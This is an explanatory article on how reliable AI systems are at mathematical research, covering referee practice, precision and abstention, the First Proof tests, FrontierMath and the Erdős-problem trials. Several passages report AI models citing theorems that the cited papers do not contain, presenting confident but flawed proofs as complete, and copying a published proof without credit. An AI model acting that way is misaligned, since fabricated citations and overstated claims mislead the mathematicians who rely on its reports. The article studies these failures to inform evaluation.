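# The reliability of AI systems as autonomous mathematical researchers, and the case for human verification

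## What it means for an AI system to be reliable at mathematical research

Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before, including some of the best-known open problems. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write arguments in mathematical prose or computer code. The same systems fail on many of the research problems they are given. Some of their proofs contain errors, repeat published work or settle a different question from the one posed. A system is reliable to the extent that a mathematician can depend on what it produces, which a single test score rarely captures.

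### Proofs and how referees check them

A proof derives a new statement, the theorem, by logical steps from statements that mathematicians already accept. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is always even. This proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs of even numbers, while testing individual pairs can only cover finitely many.

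In principle, every such chain of reasoning leads back to axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematics, but hardly anyone follows it that far. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) describes how authors instead build on published results, and mistakes often arise when they misapply them. For example, an article may state an assumption near the beginning that applies to everything after it, and a later author may quote one of its theorems word for word but miss the assumption. Authors also leave out steps they regard as routine, since a proof with every step written out would be too long for anyone to take in, and these omissions can hide serious errors.

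Before a journal publishes a proof, an editor normally sends it to a referee, an anonymous expert who judges whether the result is correct and worth publishing. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and found that journals usually ask a single referee to check correctness. The interviewees put the average effort at eight to ten hours, though one considered 50 hours not unusual and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the overall structure of the argument, identify the steps it most depends on, and examine those closely, skipping steps they could fill in themselves. They also tend to read less strictly when the author has a good record in the area. The interviewees agreed that the author is primarily responsible for any error that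 gets through review.

These shortcuts are reasonable when the author is a specialist with a reputation to lose. They are less clearly suited to text from a language model, where a mistake may be in a line that looks standard. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from work on Aletheia, a mathematical research system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. A model with web search supported an argument with a "classical result" from a 1976 paper. The paper exists, but it does not contain the result. An experienced referee in a hurry might well accept such a citation without checking it.

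### Research problems and competition problems

Much of the early evidence about AI and mathematics came from competitions, especially the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have two days to write full proofs for six problems. The problems require ingenuity, but the organisers already know the solutions, and a proof is usually a few pages long and needs only theorems from the school curriculum.

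A research-level problem is a question that arose in a mathematician's own work and had no published answer when the system attempted it. The statement to be proved may be false or beyond the reach of present methods, and there is no model solution, so graders must judge an attempted proof on its own merits. The useful techniques are scattered across a literature that takes people years of postgraduate study to learn. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) attributed language models' often superficial grasp of advanced subjects to a scarcity of training data. Research also requires finding something new, which contests do not.

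In figures from early 2026, Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 Olympiad-style problems but roughly 46% on a set of PhD-level exercises, which are still easier than open problems. Feng and colleagues cautioned that successes on research questions were rare at the time, and that the system made no progress by itself on most of the research-level problems in their wider testing.

### Solve rate, precision and abstention

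A statement such as "the system solved 30% of the problems" leaves out what happened with the other 70%. The system may have reported that it had no solution, or it may have produced 70 confident and wrong proofs. Three quantities keep these cases apart. Suppose that people pose *N* problems, that the system puts forward *A* answers as correct, and that *C* of those answers really are correct. Then:

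- solve rate = *C* / *N*, the share of all problems that the system solves;
- precision = *C* / *A*, the share of its offered answers that are correct;
- abstention rate = (*N* − *A*) / *N*, where abstention means that the system reports having no solution instead of offering a wrong one.

In an invented example, a system is given 100 problems, answers 40 of them and gets 30 right. Its solve rate is 30%, its precision 75% and its abstention rate 60%. The solve rate equals the precision multiplied by the share of problems answered (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30), so a system that abstains often can have a low solve rate and a high precision. For comparison, a second invented system never abstains and gets 35 answers right. The last two rows assume that an expert needs nine hours to check each answer, the middle of the range that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave for refereeing.

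| | System that abstains | System that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 100 | 100 |
| Answers offered | 40 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 35 |
| Wrong answers offered | 10 | 65 |
| Solve rate | 30% | 35% |
| Precision | 75% | 35% |
| Total checking time | 360 hours | 900 hours |
| Checking time per correct result | 12 hours | about 26 hours |

The second system has the higher solve rate, but a mathematician who has to check the answers would probably choose the first. If one check takes *h* hours, each correct result requires *h* × *A* / *C* hours of checking, which is *h* divided by the precision and does not depend on the solve rate. A fixed *h* is a crude assumption, since some wrong proofs can be spotted in minutes and others take weeks.

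Precision also has weaknesses. A system that correctly answers one easy problem and abstains on the other 99 has a precision of 100%, so precision means little without the solve rate. A precision of 75% on one set of problems may not hold for harder problems or for another field. Someone who wants one particular problem solved, and can check many failed attempts, may reasonably care more about the solve rate.

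Some existing systems abstain when they cannot solve a problem. At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model solved five problems and offered no answer to the sixth. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei, one of the model's developers, described its ability to recognise what it did not know as an early sign of progress. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises and got more than 82% of those right, so its overall score of about 46% reflects abstention far more than error. Feng and colleagues reported that these abstentions made their work with mathematicians more efficient.

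### Correct, new and an answer to the question

Before counting an AI system's correct answers, we must decide what "correct" includes. Granville recalled that the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood would ask of a paper: "Is it new? Is it correct? Is it surprising?" Surprise is a matter of taste and importance, not reliability. To count as reliable, a result must be correct and new, and it must answer the question asked. Human verification means that people check that a result meets all three requirements, with or without software.

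Human colleagues seldom need to tell each other that a proof should answer the intended question, because an author usually knows why the question was of interest. AI systems can fail this requirement even when their mathematics is correct. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a public database of questions posed by Paul Erdős, all listed as "open". The system offered 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200. They found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős plainly did not intend, often one that made it trivial. Of the 13 that addressed the intended question, nine turned out to have solutions in the literature already. The remaining four were new, and two of these settled only part of a problem.

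The precision of this one run is thus 31.5% if a technically valid proof is enough, 6.5% if the proof must also address the intended question, and 2% if it must also be new. Even the last figure may be too high, since Feng and colleagues acknowledged that they could have missed earlier solutions. One of the nine had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had resolved an Erdős problem. Finding such a remark takes a search of the literature, and often somebody who knows the field, because checking the logic of a proof would not reveal it.

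### Autonomous runs and AI-assisted research

It also matters whether a reliability figure describes an AI system working alone or with people. In an autonomous run, people give the system only the problem and don't intervene until it returns an answer. In AI-assisted research, people choose, steer or check the work along the way. Aletheia's early results include both kinds. It calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention in the mathematics, although people wrote the final paper. For another paper, on networks of interacting particles, it supplied a strategy that two mathematicians turned into a rigorous proof. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relayed a similar contrast in later work, between one mathematician's months of expert guidance of an AI model and a large set of OpenAI results that came mostly from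 single prompts.

When people intervene, they discard bad ideas and repair weak steps before anyone counts the errors, so a high success rate reflects the team's work and does not show how the system would perform alone. A run can still be autonomous if the model uses a harness, the software that lets it search, use tools, check drafts and retry, because the harness counts as part of the system. In Aletheia's harness, one component generates a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises. The cycle continues until the checking component approves a draft or the attempts run out.

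### Proof assistants

Software can take over part of the checking. A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation precise enough to leave no gaps for the reader to fill. The one that mathematicians use most is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A beginner's example in overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a programmer's introduction to Lean, is the theorem that 2 equals 2:

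```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the sign `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. Lean accepts this line, but it reports an error if the statement is changed to 2 = 3 and the proof stays the same. Every proof must pass a check by the kernel, a small core of the program, as Breitner (2026) explained in *Riemann con leche*. Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, put its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate study, but only selected research topics.

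Formalisation, the translation of a statement or proof into such a language, used to be very slow. Hales recalled that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do much of this translation, which reduces the work of checking and makes low precision more tolerable. But a proof assistant checks only correctness. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but nobody would publish that. People must also check, among other things, that the formal statement matches the ordinary one, as Tao (2026) stressed in *Palomar* when announcing a public registry of Lean proofs.

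### From the 2025 Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Findings in this field go out of date within months. In February 2026, Luong and Mirrokni did not claim any "major advance" in mathematics for Google DeepMind's systems, but figures from that period describe models that newer ones have since far surpassed.

- July 2025: systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal, as Scientific American reported.
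- December 2025: Aletheia attempted the 700 Erdős problems.
- March 2026: the company Math Inc. announced that AI had formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions.
- 4 September 2026: Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) described as the final entry on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. The AI system had generated 13 million lines of code in 11 days.
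- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a formalisation in Lean.
- October 2026: OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers that had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's Claude model, and its correctness was certified a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

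## Controlled tests on unpublished research problems

A solve rate means little unless the testers fix the problems in advance and can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is hard to arrange for research mathematics. If a solution is public, it may be in a model's training data or the model may find it on the web, so a correct answer may reflect recall or search more than reasoning. Since February 2026, a group of mathematicians has been running First Proof, a series of tests using problems that their contributors have solved but not yet published.

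### How First Proof chooses its problems

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in *First Proof*. Each came from the research of a different team member, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The fields ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. One question was whether every network contains a sizeable set of points whose links to one another make up, in a precise sense, only a small part of the network. Most of the ten were lemmas (intermediate steps toward a larger theorem), and many were too minor to publish on their own.

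The organisers kept the answers encrypted until 13 February 2026, but secrecy was imperfect because they had first tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial systems to find the models' limits. They switched off the option that lets companies train on such chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The organisers also used the trials to check the literature, excluding any question for which a model found an earlier answer that the question's author had not known about.

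First Proof tests one stage of research, answering a question that has already been formulated. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth studying and develop the theories in which to pose them, but Abouzaid and colleagues left those activities out because they had no way to measure them.

### Round one, February 2026

The first round was an informal experiment. Anyone could take part with any AI system, and participants had about a week. The organisers set no grading scheme and did not check how much people helped the systems. In their own trials, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best public models at the time, one attempt at many of the questions. The models struggled with a considerable share of them.

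Two companies documented their entries in some detail. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and rated at least five (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as very likely correct. OpenAI had at first included Problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The model was still in training that week, and it solved Problems 9 and 10 early on and the others as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. This was AI-assisted research, so it is hard to say how many of the five the model would have solved from the questions alone.

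Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, the system that had attempted 700 Erdős problems two months earlier. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* reports that it solved six of the ten problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), according to a majority vote of expert assessors. The experts disagreed only on Problem 8. InfoQ (2026) reported that five of seven accepted the proof, while the other two thought it lacked details. On the remaining four problems, Aletheia either reported finding no solution or ran out of time.

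*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) analysed two answers that Aletheia gave to Problem 7, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. The problem counts as solved because one answer was right, but a mathematician who had received only the other would have had a convincing false proof. Aletheia's six accepted solutions and four abstentions suggest very high precision, but that count does not reflect the flawed answer.

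The two companies' lists together cover every problem except 1 and 3. The Harvard Mathematics Department gave a more cautious total of at least six problems for all entrants combined. According to its article, the organisers wanted stricter rules because mathematicians found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet, and in some cases nobody could tell how far people had guided the AI. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes a reporter, Howlett, as saying that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules forbade human mathematical input.

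### The second batch, June 2026

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test in the second round themselves and recruited referees to grade the results (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). According to *Nature*, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

The contributors supplied problems with proofs of up to eight pages and, before any testing, wrote down what was new in the proof and how hard they thought the problem was. A human expert refereed each of their solutions. The contributors also tried the problems on several public models, this time through a service that retained no data and with a limit of 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers chose. The selection therefore leans towards problems that were hard for the models of April 2026, and the page limit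 excludes long arguments, so the ten are not a random sample of what mathematicians work on.

Four systems took part:

- ProofCouncil, a harness by the IMProofBench team, based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which relied chiefly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro;
- the UCLA Moonshot Harness, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro;
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself, with one prompt per problem;
- Momus, a Princeton harness built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

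The organisers started each harness on a machine they had rented and gave it a file with the ten problems. Each harness had 24 hours to return ten papers of at most 12 pages each, and nobody could intervene during the run.

Thirty referees then graded the papers, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They saw animal names in place of the systems' names, and at least two experts read each paper. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The organisers told referees to call a revision minor if they would trust a competent specialist to repair the error without checking the repair. A correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced. The editors turned the reports into one verdict per paper, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

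| Problem and field | Contributors' time or estimate | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | several days | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | about 4 years, on and off, for a closely related conjecture | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | not given | minor | reject | reject | reject |
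| 4. Metric geometry | about 2 weeks, part-time | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | no output | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | a few hours | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | not given | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | not given | minor | minor | minor | reject |
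| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passed** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Between them, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed the most, with six. It produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven". Momus's developers found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so its score probably understates what the design can do.

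Of the 39 papers, 17 passed, a precision of 44% if we count every paper as an offered solution. Four of the failed papers were openly presented as incomplete: ProofCouncil's on Problem 4, UCLA's on Problem 5, and Momus's on Problems 2 and 5. If we count these as abstentions, precision rises to 49%. Either way, a mathematician given only one of these papers had about an even chance of holding a usable proof. The referees spent the equivalent of about one and a half working days checking each paper.

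The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do. Two systems gave flawless proofs for Problem 6, on which two mathematicians had spent four to five months. No system came close on Problem 4, which had taken its contributor a third of his working time for two weeks. The organisers observed that the systems did best where a problem resembled results already in the literature. The clearest case is Problem 2, whose contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently published a proof of a closely related conjecture about paper Möbius bands. All three successful systems adapted that proof. Schwartz had written beforehand that someone could solve the new problem fairly quickly if they knew the earlier solution, but might otherwise work on it for years.

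The harnesses improved results modestly but cost much more. UCLA's system passed as many problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it runs on, and cost about 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT and cost 27 times as much. It cost about $530 per passed problem, compared with $23 for ChatGPT.

### A new proof and an invented theorem

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem concerns a quantity that varies along a line and over time, such as the height of a string with both ends fixed. The string tends to smooth out, random noise disturbs it at every point, and an extra push acts only where the height is exactly zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Because the push is concentrated at a single height, it is too irregular for the standard methods of proving that there is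 only one.

ProofCouncil began with this irregular push. Its proof divides time into short intervals, approximates the push's effect on each, and uses a known theorem, the stochastic sewing lemma, to control the errors when combining them. The resulting estimate shows that the push is a small disturbance of a simpler equation whose equilibrium is already known. A classical argument then shows that there is at most one equilibrium. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless and complained only about the presentation, such as undefined notation. The approach differed from the contributors' own and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

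Problem 4 concerned maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge the area of any surface. The task was to prove that if the first box is much thinner than the second, then either the product of its two longest sides or its volume must exceed a certain bound. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced this in a few easy steps from a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement to be proved. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

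Both answers cite the literature and derive consequences from it. ProofCouncil cited a real theorem and then did the difficult work of showing that it applied, whereas ChatGPT left the difficult step entirely to its citation. ChatGPT's other four failures were similar, each relying at the decisive step on references that did not supply the argument needed. On Problem 5, for example, it claimed a complete proof but cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker condition that allows exceptions. The organisers thought that a non-specialist would have had difficulty finding the mistake. OpenAI had supplied a prompt telling the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have contributed by discouraging abstention.

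Even the correct proofs often did not credit their sources. Several solutions to Problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper closely, in places line by line, and reused its terminology and the labels in its constructions. Two of the three solutions that passed did not cite the paper. The organisers said a human author would have been "flagged for plagiarism". Under the grading rules, an otherwise passing solution could not fail for this, so the scores in the table measure correctness and are a poor guide to whether a solution was ready to publish.

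### The third batch, October 2026

The organisers changed the scoring for the third batch. Referees marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and an incorrect solution could now receive a negative mark. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI theorem proving, notes that a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness, so the evaluation now took account of the burden of reading a wrong proof. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its referees' average was at least 0.5. If, as a simplification, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that estimates its answer is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for submitting it, which is better than the zero for a blank submission only if *p* is above one half.

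First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their base models. Each again had 24 hours and no human help on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages.

| System | Base model | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | mainly GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | none besides itself | 7 |
| MerLean, from an independent team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
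| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system, a marked improvement over June. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but ProofCouncil's figure is correct only if its June score includes the problem it lost to server errors. Costs fell from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model. By October, newer models had replaced those tested in June.

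Harnesses did not always help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and passed three fewer problems than the model did alone. Humanize ran on a model that anyone can download. All of its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

Siege was the only system to withhold solutions on a large scale. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to submit anything on Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. It passed three of the five problems it answered, a precision of 60%. GPT-6 Astra submitted ten solutions and passed seven, so its precision was at least 70%. Abstention is useful only if a system can tell its good proofs from its bad ones, and a larger share of Siege's answers failed than of GPT-6 Astra's. Siege gave only five answers, though,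 so one more pass would have reversed the order.

The same caution applies to all the scores. If we treat the ten problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89% for a system that passes seven and about 60% to 98% for a system that passes nine. These ranges overlap widely, so the test cannot establish that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra alone on problems of this kind, although it clearly separates both from Humanize. We also cannot pool the batches to get a larger sample, because *From Solvers to Research* points out that both the problems and the scoring rules had changed.

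The systems did worse on writing and attribution than on correctness. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average mark for exposition. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in a fourth batch in January 2027.

### Benchmarks that software can grade

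First Proof needs about 30 experts for each set of ten problems. Other benchmarks avoid this by asking questions whose answers a program can check. The best known is FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It contains several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours to days to solve, and each answer is a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program can instantly compare the system's answer with the stored one, so testers can use far more problems and repeat the test with every new model.

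In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, that no AI system had solved before, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. AI systems have now solved every problem in the tier, but this total combines the successes of different models over time, so GPT-6 Astra would not necessarily solve them all in one run.

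A program that checks only the final number will accept a correct one even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A system may, for example, guess the number from a pattern in small cases, an argument that a referee would reject. Many research questions also have no short answer to check. Problem 6 in First Proof's second batch, for example, asked for a proof that a certain object always exists. Outsiders cannot examine most FrontierMath problems, because Epoch AI keeps them private to prevent leaks. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues noted in February 2026 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to some of the problems and solutions.

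Several newer benchmarks make other compromises between rigour and convenience. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, each with a unique answer, and LemmaBench, which takes its problems from recent preprints to reduce the risk that models have seen them. IMProofBench, from the team behind ProofCouncil, combines questions that a program can grade with full proofs that a human expert must grade. In benchmarks of formal proof, a proof assistant can check every step, but the older ones are now too easy to be informative. *From Solvers to Research* records that by July 2025 a system called Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition and course-level problems.

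In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom apply formal checking to open problems. Bloom, who maintains the public database of Erdős problems, selected for interest and difficulty 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone with a budget of $300 per problem. The benchmark responds to weaknesses that Terence Tao had identified in the evidence from announced breakthroughs: companies publish successes but not failures, they often leave out the costs, and outsiders cannot tell how much people helped or how much of the answer was already in the literature. A fixed list and a fixed budget deal with all of these except the last.

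GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two of the 68 problems, and the four other AI models scored zero. Astra had passed seven of ten problems in First Proof's third batch for an average of under $4 each, so budget is unlikely to explain the gap. The requirement to write the proof in Lean may explain some of it, but the main cause is probably the problems themselves. Every First Proof problem had a solution of at most 12 pages, which a mathematician had found with existing methods. Nobody knows whether the Erdős conjectures have short proofs, or which of them are true, and Bloom deliberately chose difficult ones.

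First Proof is the better guide for a mathematician stuck on a lemma, while 3% is more realistic for someone hoping to settle a well-known conjecture on a small budget. Neither figure measures what a laboratory can achieve by spending far more. For example, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations used on the order of 10,000 AI agents at once, which no benchmark capped at $300 per problem could reproduce.

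## Large-scale attempts on open problems and how many succeed

First Proof can grade its entrants because every problem already has a human solution. Developers have also run AI systems on hundreds or thousands of problems that, as far as they knew, nobody had solved. These problems have no answer key, so the reported success rate depends on how thoroughly people check the answers. It also depends on whether the developer reports failures.

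### The trial on 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom launched his website of Erdős problems in 2023. By early 2026 it tracked 1,179 problems and classed 483 of them as solved. On this site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems on the site, all of which turned out to have solutions in the literature.

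In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The team could not have graded 700 answers, so it narrowed them down in three steps. Aletheia's own checking component, which reads proofs in ordinary language, approved 212 answers as potentially correct. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then reviewed these quickly, accepting that some of their judgements would be unreliable, and kept 27. Specialists examined those closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

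| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered by Aletheia | 212 | 30.3% | |
| Clearly right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
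| Of these 13, already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Of these 13, new in whole or in part | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |

The graders marked the other 12 answers as ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. The solve rate was 1.9%, or 0.7% if we count only new results. People had to grade about 15 answers for each one that addressed the intended question and 40 for each new result. Most wrong answers presumably took far less time to grade than a full referee's report would, but with so many answers to grade for each success, the team needed a quick first screening.

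The true solve rate may have been slightly higher. Nobody graded answers to the 488 problems for which Aletheia's checking component approved none, and the component may have rejected some correct proofs. The quick human screening could also have discarded a few.

### Why so many correct answers did not count

In most of the 50 answers to unintended questions, Aletheia misread a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site includes explanations of its conventions, but the team had not given these to Aletheia. Some statements had become too easy because a condition was missing, either from Erdős's own papers or because somebody left it out when copying the problem onto the site.

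For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, which the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's formulation in that paper was flawed, so the team did not count the solution.

Feng and colleagues found that the longest and most laborious step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. This step reduced the number of new solutions from as many as nine to five. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the same team's broader account of Aletheia, reports only four, evidently because one of the partial solutions was reclassified as having an earlier solution. The number of new results from a mass trial is therefore likely to fall as more people examine them, even if every proof is correct.

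### What the 13 successes contained

For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia located a solution that had already been published. For three more, it constructed a solution that human auditors later found in the literature. Feng and colleagues searched the records of the model's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied these solutions, but it could have learned them during training. One of the three, Problem 397, was a variant of a question from a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Olympiad.

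Three of the five new results settled only part of a problem. Problem 654 is whether, given *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a simple counterexample with points on two perpendicular lines, at distances from the crossing that are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other. Every point has fewer than three-quarters of *n* different distances to the rest. This answers the question as the site stated it, but Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong, so the team counted the solution as partial.

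The two complete solutions were to Problems 652 and 1051. Problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, which Aletheia cited with the wrong exponents. Problem 1051 was the most substantial. It concerns increasing whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … that grow so fast that *a*ₙ is eventually larger than *c* raised to the power 2ⁿ, for some fixed *c* above 1. The question is whether the infinite sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it.

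Aletheia's proof that it must be irrational starts by supposing the opposite, that the sum equals a fraction *p*/*q*:

1. Let *P* be the product of the first *n* numbers and let *R* be what remains of the sum after its first *n* − 1 terms. Multiplying *R* by *q* and by *P* clears all the denominators, so *qPR* is a whole number. It is also positive, so it is at least 1.
2. Now suppose that the numbers grow regularly, with *a*ₙ close to *L*ᵐ, where *m* = 2ⁿ and *L* is above 1. Then *P* is roughly *L*²ᵐ and *R* is roughly *L*⁻³ᵐ.
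3. So *qPR* is roughly *q* × *L*⁻ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It cannot also stay at or above 1, so the sum is not a fraction.

Most of the actual proof deals with sequences that grow irregularly. It shows that if the sum were a fraction, the numbers would have to grow in the regular way that step 2 assumes. Kevin Barreto, one of the team, formalised the proof in Lean, and the mathematicians generalised it in a further paper with help from Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think.

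Feng and colleagues called Problem 1051 only "slightly non-trivial" and judged that none of the five new results was enough for a research paper. They thought the right expert could have solved any of the problems easily, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. The trial is therefore better evidence about neglected problems than about difficult ones. It also used a system from December 2025, and OpenAI's releases of the following summer and autumn involved much better-known questions.

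### Ten results and an unknown number of attempts

In early August 2026 OpenAI released ten results that an internal version of Astra had produced. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems came from fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography, and were of substantial interest to specialists in each. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Not all ten were full solutions. The announcement, as quoted by Human Progress, said that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem.

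It also called them "a selection of ten results" and mentioned that OpenAI evaluates its models on open research problems during development, but it did not say what the ten were selected from. Willison (2026), on a blog about software and AI, noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Readers could not work out the solve rate from the proofs alone, since ten results would be 50% of 20 attempted problems but 1% of 1,000.

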